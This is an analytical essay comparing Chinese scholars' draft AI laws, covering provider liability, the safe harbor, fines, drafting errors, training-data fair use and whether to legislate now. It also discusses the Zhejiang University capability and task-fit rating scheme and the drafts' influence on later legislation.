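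A narrower exception would answer both concerns. It could protect a provider that cannot stop the illegal use, but not one that still hosts the model for the wrongdoer. Chinese courts already seem to consider what a company does with an open model. Just Security describes a copyright ruling in which the defendant's duty of care depended on how it had modified a model and used it commercially.

Article 95 excludes free open-source AI, so people harmed by such AI could not rely on the draft's presumption of fault, though liability under the Civil Code would remain.

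### Safe harbor for what users do

A safe harbor protects a service provider from liability for its users' wrongs if it responds properly to a notice of infringement. Under Article 87 of the Scholars' Draft, a person whose rights a user has infringed can ask the provider to block prompts or close the user's account. The notice must include initial evidence and the person's real identity. The provider must forward the notice to the user and act in time, or it is jointly liable with the user for any further damage. If the provider already knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing, it shares liability for the whole loss.

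Because the provider forwards the notice, a woman who reports a fake sexual image of herself might have to reveal her name to the man who made it, which could deter victims from reporting. The law could let the provider check her identity without passing it on.

The rule works best when the user is clearly responsible, such as when they ask for a copy of a famous cartoon character. It fits less well when the model produces harmful content that nobody requested. An internet platform stores what its users upload, whereas an AI provider's own system generates the content.

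Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, accepts this difference but would still apply the safe harbor by analogy in copyright cases, as Chinese courts have done with other new internet services. If a prompt reliably produces infringing material, Xiong would allow the required response to include changing the model's parameters, because removing one image does not stop the model from making another.

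Courts have also considered the industry's growth. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), courts warn that heavy duties could stifle AI providers, but they expect more care from providers that profit. A provider may meet its duty by showing that it tried to prevent infringement or that infringing content was hard to identify.

Model Law 1.0 has no safe harbor. Version 3.0 includes one for generative AI, which Zhou and colleagues present as a way to balance innovation and accountability when it is unclear who or what caused the harm. But that uncertainty already makes a victim's case difficult, and a safe harbor could make it harder. A safe harbor limited to infringements by users, with a duty to prevent repetition, would be easier to defend.

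### Maximum fines

Under both drafts, the authorities first order the company to correct the breach, issue a warning and confiscate any illegal income. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to RMB 1 million. For serious breaches, Article 61 of Model Law 1.0 allows a fine of up to RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue. Article 82 of the Scholars' Draft sets the same RMB 50 million limit but raises the percentage to 5%. Both drafts also allow personal fines of up to RMB 1 million for responsible managers, and the Scholars' Draft lets the authorities bar them from senior posts for a time.

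| Previous year's revenue | Fixed limit in both drafts | Model Law 1.0, 4% | Scholars' Draft, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB 10 billion | RMB 50 million | RMB 400 million | RMB 500 million |
| RMB 200 million | RMB 50 million | RMB 8 million | RMB 10 million |

Neither translation states whether the higher or the lower limit applies, and the Chinese text of Model Law 1.0 is also unclear. RMB 50 million is a quarter of the smaller firm's annual revenue but only half of one per cent of the larger firm's, which the larger firm might accept as a cost of doing business. Adding the words "whichever is higher" would give the law more force against large companies, but a separate limit for small firms would then be sensible.

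### Errors in the penalties of Model Law 1.0

Article 63 punishes companies that develop or provide listed AI without a permit. The maximum fine is 4% of the previous year's revenue, with no fixed-sum alternative. A start-up with no revenue that year would owe no fine, even if it had spent heavily on training a model, though the regulator could still order it to stop. A firm with revenue of RMB 200 million would face a fine of at most RMB 8 million for working without a permit, but might be fined RMB 50 million under Article 61 for a serious failure to carry out audits.

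The article also cites Article 32, which lets people ask the regulator for clarification, when it should cite Article 24, which contains the permit requirement. The Chinese original on DigiChina has the same mistake and the same revenue-only fine, so the translators did not introduce either. In the Chinese, the article also calls the text 本规定 ("these provisions") where neighbouring articles use 本法 ("this law"). The drafters may have adapted the article from another document and not updated the references.

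Article 64 has a similar problem. The Chinese version includes a paragraph, missing from the English, about providers that close a service without cancelling their filing. That paragraph cites Article 42, which covers developers of listed AI, instead of Article 49, which covers cancellation.

The most serious gap for safety is in Article 61, whose general penalties cover breaches of Articles 34 to 51 but not Article 33, which requires testing a system before release. A company that skipped the test could be sued if someone was harmed, but it could not be fined under Article 61 for skipping it. The public descriptions of versions 2.0 and 3.0 mention liability and enforcement only in general terms and report no correction of these articles.

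### Leniency for companies with compliance systems

Both drafts reward companies that have working systems for following the law. Under Article 69 of Model Law 1.0, if an evaluation finds a company's compliance system effective, the regulator treats its breach as minor and exempts the company from punishment. In criminal cases, prosecutors may decide not to charge the company or may recommend a lighter sentence.

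Under Article 93 of the Scholars' Draft, the company must also cooperate with the investigation, correct the problem and accept punishment to have an administrative penalty reduced or waived. For leniency on a criminal penalty, it must admit guilt. Leniency is optional in both cases, even if the company meets the conditions.

The argument for such rules is that a good compliance system may prevent harm, while a fine comes only afterward. Companies may also report problems sooner if they expect credit for doing so. However, a company could write impressive procedures and ignore them. Model Law 1.0 guards against this less well than the Scholars' Draft, because Article 69 does not name the evaluator, require the company to repair the damage or exclude serious breaches. A company whose model injured hundreds of people could in principle have its violation classed as minor. The Scholars' Draft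 sets better conditions. Neither draft's article takes away a victim's right to compensation.

### Copyrighted training data

Developers train models on large amounts of text and images that other people own. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), Chinese copyright law has no specific exception for this, so training on such works is legally risky.

Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft would let a developer use copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differs from the data's original purpose, does not affect its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The developer would also have to identify the source conspicuously. According to a note with the translation of the draft by Zhang and colleagues, the article would permit training "in most cases".

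The exception would spare developers from negotiating with millions of owners, which only the richest companies could attempt. But authors would lose both payment and the right to refuse. The outcome would probably depend on the condition about harm to owners. A novelist might accept that a model learns grammar from a book, but object if it then writes imitations that compete with the original. Article 24 leaves courts to decide whether such competition counts as harm.

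Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has argued that most AI training in China fails the existing legal standard for fair use (MLex, *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*, July 2026). Two of Article 24's conditions closely resemble tests already in copyright law, so courts that agreed with Hu might refuse the new exception too. The duty to identify sources is hard to apply to a model trained on billions of documents. A published list of datasets might be workable, but an individual author would learn little from it.

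Version 3.0 of the Model Law concentrates on open-source models. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported that this version recommends clearer fair-use rules for training them. The public benefits in return because anyone can use and study the finished model. But an author's loss is the same whether the model is open or closed, and a company could train an open model under the fair-use exception and then sell a service based on it. Paying authors once the company earns money from the model would reduce that problem without stopping free research.

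## Whether China should pass one AI law now, and how far the drafts have counted

Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui disagree about permits, but in 2024 both argued that China needs a single AI law. Other Chinese scholars want the country to keep adding narrower rules until lawmakers understand the technology better. In 2026 the government promised comprehensive legislation but gave no date, which is consistent with both views.

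### Zhang Linghan's law of general provisions

In a 2024 law journal article, *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI Law does China need?"), Zhang argued that the law should aim to promote development and put people at the centre. She proposed a law of "general provisions" (总则式), which would fix common principles and institutions and leave lawmakers to add the details step by step in later rules. China made its Civil Code in a similar way, passing the General Provisions in 2017 and the full code in 2020.

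Zhang said more about the first two aims in the Beihang symposium. She called China a "leading chaser" (领先的追赶者) in AI and repeated an official slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. She therefore argued for lighter duties for providers, some tolerance for error, and state help with computing power, algorithms and data. The slogan could justify dropping any safety duty that slows a company down, but Zhang would keep the extra duties for critical AI.

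In her account, putting people at the centre means placing ethics review ahead of the law's other principles and giving users rights to equal treatment, information, privacy and refusal. Developers and providers would also have to build special functions for people who struggle with digital technology. The draft weakens this promise by excluding free and open-source AI. People who use such AI would not get these rights from the law, although the existing privacy statute would still protect their personal data.

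Zhang would have regulators prepare for unforeseeable risks by revising the classes of AI as the technology changes, sharing warnings and rehearsing emergency plans. Two of her co-drafters, Zheng Zhifeng and Cheng Ying, argued that the law itself should stay general. Zheng wanted it to leave unsettled questions, such as property rights in data, to later statutes. Cheng thought it "better coarse than fine" (宜粗不宜细), with separate industry laws on road tests for self-driving cars and on liability in medicine. The Scholars' Draft follows this advice only in part, since it has more than 90 articles and special rules for nine uses of AI, from courts to social robots.

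### Zhou Hui's case against relying on ministry rules

Zhou Hui's main argument for a statute, made in the symposium, is that the low legal rank of China's ministry rules and local AI laws limits what they can cover and what tools they can use. For example, a ministry cannot create a new kind of permit through its own rules, so the negative list would need a statute, or at least a State Council regulation.

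A rule's legal rank also matters in court. The lawyer Zeng Lin made this point in Procuratorate Daily's October article on AI legislation, *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). The 2023 measures on generative AI tell providers not to infringe intellectual property when they train models. They are ministry rules, however, so a judge can use them to help decide how careful a company should have been but cannot base a finding of copyright infringement directly on them.

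Zhou, like Zhang, accepted that it was too early to answer some questions. He thought the law should state a direction on those and leave space for later provisions. The two scholars therefore agree more about timing than their drafts do about permits.

Zhao Jingwu, another of Zhang's co-drafters, made a bolder claim in the symposium. He wrote that new products such as the video generator Sora had not produced effects far beyond what lawmakers had imagined, and that the risks of AI had settled into recognisable types. That claim has not held up, and a law based on the risks of 2024 would soon have needed amending. Procuratorate Daily opened its October 2026 article with OpenAI's decision in August to slow the expansion of its models because of rising risks.

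### What the two scholars have said since

Version 3.0 of the Model Law shows that in 2025, a year after the symposium, Zhou's group still wanted a full statute with permits.

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed local AI laws in 2022, and by October 2026 a second group of cities and provinces was preparing its own. That month Zhang, who now heads an AI law institute at her university, said in the state news weekly Outlook (*AI立法地方探路*, 2026) that these local efforts were scouting the path for national legislation. This fits her step-by-step approach of 2024. She did not give a date for a national law or discuss the risks of the most advanced models.

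She had said more about international rules in 2024. She treated good law as part of the competition between countries, cited that March's United Nations resolution on AI, and called for China to play a larger role in global governance.

Shi Jianzhong, a vice president of Zhang's university and a senior government adviser, has been more direct about timing. Shi called in a newspaper article for lawmakers to press ahead with an AI law, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). This is evidence of support at Zhang's university, though not of her own view.

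### The case for sector rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng works at the same CASS institute as Zhou Hui and also expects a unified law eventually. But in the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi defended passing narrower rules first. Zhi argued that industries use AI so differently that rules for each field can be more precise, while a law covering everything may end up as a set of empty principles. Meanwhile, according to Zhi, national lawmakers could learn from court cases, local laws and pilot schemes.

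Zhi said the time for an AI law would not be right until lawmakers understood how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the existing rules work in practice. These conditions are sensible, but none has a threshold for deciding when it has been met. The first may never be met because AI keeps changing, so it could justify waiting indefinitely.

Zhi also conceded part of Zhou's argument. Zhi wanted China to raise its rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from ministry level to a higher legal rank over the next three to five years. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, wanted legislation to focus on an overall framework for who decides what and by which procedure, which is close to Zhang's general provisions. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) merges the two scholars' answers in English, so readers could easily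 attribute Dai's framework to Zhi.

The labelling rules of September 2025 are an example of what ministries can do without a new statute. They require a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Procuratorate Daily reported that a university team found users almost 40% more inclined to question content of unknown origin after the rules took effect. In one cross-border fake news case, the team took 12 hours to trace responsibility, compared with an earlier average of 72. The article does not name the university, and one case is weak evidence. The article also noted that many short videos and livestreams still carry no label.

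Yao Xu of Fudan University opposes a comprehensive law more firmly than Zhi does. In a May 2026 interview, *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, Yao argued that AI changes too fast for a large statute and that China should move "fast in small steps". Regulators already have ethics review, a filing procedure for generative AI, and new measures on AI that imitates human companions. Nearly 800 models had completed filing, and Yao thought it more useful to ask whether the filing procedure needed reform.

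Yao cites the European Union as a warning. Many countries copied its data protection law, and by the time their own versions took effect, the EU had begun to doubt the original. Its AI Act has also proved hard to apply to high-risk uses, and in 2025 the EU proposed to relax limits on training data. Yao goes too far in saying that Europe's weakness in digital technology began with the data protection law, because American companies were well ahead before it existed. The point about copying is stronger, since a country that has just passed a law cannot easily revise it when the EU changes the original.

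### What narrower rules cannot do

Zhang and Zhou wrote before these interviews, but their 2024 arguments answer some of the objections. Yao objects to an "all-encompassing" law, and Zhang proposed a much more limited one. The regulator could update Zhou's list without an amendment to the statute. Neither feature answers Zhi's objection that lawmakers may not yet know what to regulate.

Waiting also has a drawback, which several of the experts in Procuratorate Daily's article described with the "Collingridge dilemma". Intervention is easy early in a technology's life, when the risks are hard to see, but by the time they are clear, changing course has become difficult.

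Zhi and Zhang both value local legislation as a source of experience, but it creates another problem because each new local law might add a different duty for companies. Under Jiangsu's draft, as Outlook describes it, a company that sells a tool for screening loan applicants would have to explain a decision in plain terms when the person affected asks. Hangzhou's draft instead requires an assessment of the algorithm's fairness and an explanation to users of its basic principles and limits. The company could do both. People Outlook interviewed wanted national legislation for liability, citizens' rights and other matters that cross provincial borders.

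Some of the drafters' proposals also require a national statute. The Civil Code lets a court presume fault only where the law provides for it, so neither a ministry nor a judge could introduce the liability rule that both drafts contain. But the legislature could add that rule to an existing statute instead of passing a single AI law. Similarly, Zeng expects revisions of the Copyright Law and guidance from the courts to settle the rules on training data. A single AI law makes most sense for matters that no existing statute covers, such as which agency is in charge and which systems need permission.

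### Zhejiang University's alternative to a fixed list

Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes presented their own draft on 24 September 2026. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reports that the team cut the text from 174 articles to 99 in about six months. The drafters visited more than 20 companies and consulted ministries. In Caixin's October report, *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), scholars said that the draft responds to three complaints from business: duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms.

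Sun Xiaoxia, who leads one of the institutes, argued that danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgment is and the task people give it. The draft rates each separately.

| Rating | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (能) | Autonomy, access to tools, reach of decisions, power to change digital or physical surroundings | Four, from assisted processing to autonomous execution |
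| Cognitive maturity (智) | Accuracy, recognition of errors and unusual inputs, security, conditions for human takeover | Four, from basic to highly controlled |
| Task (事) | Importance of the interests affected, likely harm, number of people, whether the result is reversible | Three: low, general and high impact |

The draft presumes that tasks involving life and health, personal freedom, jobs, public safety and several other interests have a high impact. It also bans some applications regardless of their rating.

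Sun gives the example of a medical imaging model that analyses ordinary scans quickly and well but reasons poorly about rare diseases. The draft would match the model to the easier work, and Sun would move a weak system to simpler tasks before scrapping it. Model Law 1.0 is blunter, because a model is either on the negative list or off it. Sun argued that even if a system belongs to a fixed category, that alone is not enough to judge whether it suits a particular task.

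The permit approach does have two advantages. First, a company can look up its product on a list, which is why Zhou preferred one. The Zhejiang scales allow 48 combinations, and someone must decide which are mismatches. Sun acknowledged that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. Second, a permit can apply to a foundation model before training starts, whereas a test of fit needs a task, which a general-purpose model in training does not yet have.

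It is also unclear how far the Zhejiang draft would reduce procedures before launch. Sun described "graded entry" (分级准入), with higher thresholds for higher levels, but did not say whether any level requires a government permit. Companies would have to assess each version in its use and setting, and repeat the assessment when the system or task changes. A firm that updates its model every month might find this as burdensome as applying for new permits.

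### How to tell influence from resemblance

An official bill may look like a scholars' draft because officials used the draft, or because both took the same rule from somewhere else. A shared source is often enough to explain the likeness. Article 51 of the Scholars' Draft, on building security into critical systems from the start, follows a duty that the Cybersecurity Law already placed on operators of critical infrastructure. The Model Law's negative list adapts the one China uses for foreign investment. The broad aims also came from the government. Zhang said the people-centred approach of her draft put into practice the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued in October 2023. An official bill that uses the same phrase could have taken it from the Initiative.

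The government's 2025 labelling rules are no evidence that Article 48 of the Scholars' Draft, which deals with content labels, had any effect. The government issued them a year after the draft came out, but the rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media, had already required two kinds of label since January 2023, more than a year before the draft. Generated content had to carry an unobtrusive technical mark, and a conspicuous label where the public might mistake it for something real. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) treated services like ChatGPT as subject to the deep synthesis rules.

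Zhang may still have influenced the labelling rules personally. Geopolitechs, a newsletter written by a close friend of hers, reports that she contributed to official consultations on AI regulation. It also recommended her analysis of the labelling rules after their release. Neither fact shows which advice officials took, or whether any of it came from the draft.

Self-driving cars are a harder test. Article 75 of the Scholars' Draft covers them, and in August 2026 the Standing Committee began reviewing a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on them. Under the bill, the manufacturer or importer must answer for a traffic violation that happens while the car is driving itself, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

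The bill also sets conditions for using such cars on public roads, but Shenzhen, Shanghai and the central ministries had rules or pilot schemes on this before the Scholars' Draft. Wang and colleagues' case study of autonomous driving describes the same progression from local experiments to national standards. The rule on violations is a better test of the draft's influence, because lawmakers had to choose who answers for a car that no human is driving. That choice could be credited to Article 75 only if the article had proposed it before other likely sources, or if an official traced the rule to it. Officials could also have drawn on foreign examples, such as the comparable rule Britain adopted in 2024. The traffic bill also advanced separately from the AI law, which the State Council had dropped from its lists by then.

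The closest resemblance to the drafts so far is in an opinion on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained in the state broadcaster's report, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), that open-source providers can escape liability because they charge nothing and cannot control what others do next. Han Xuzhi made the same argument about control for the Scholars' Draft. But version 2.0 of the Model Law also eases liability for such providers. Yao describes the difficulty of holding open-source developers responsible as a worldwide problem, so the court could have reached its rule without either draft.

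Its rule on assisted driving requires the driver, manufacturer and seller each to pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if a court cannot determine those shares. Shen traced this rule to Article 1172 of the Civil Code.

Scholars' drafts and legislation can also influence each other. The Zhejiang team wrote its draft while studying two local bills for Hangzhou, one on the AI industry. If the city's law and the university's draft share a rule, the dates alone will not show which had it first.

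The fate of the 2005 draft privacy law is a reason to expect that little of either group's wording will survive. A government office requested that draft, which is more official encouragement than either AI draft is known to have had. Zhou Hanhua, the CASS scholar who later recounted the episode, had also wanted a new agency for personal data, as Mingli Shi noted in Webster and Zhou's forum, but the legislature relied on existing regulators. It could likewise reject the National AI Office proposed in Model Law 1.0.
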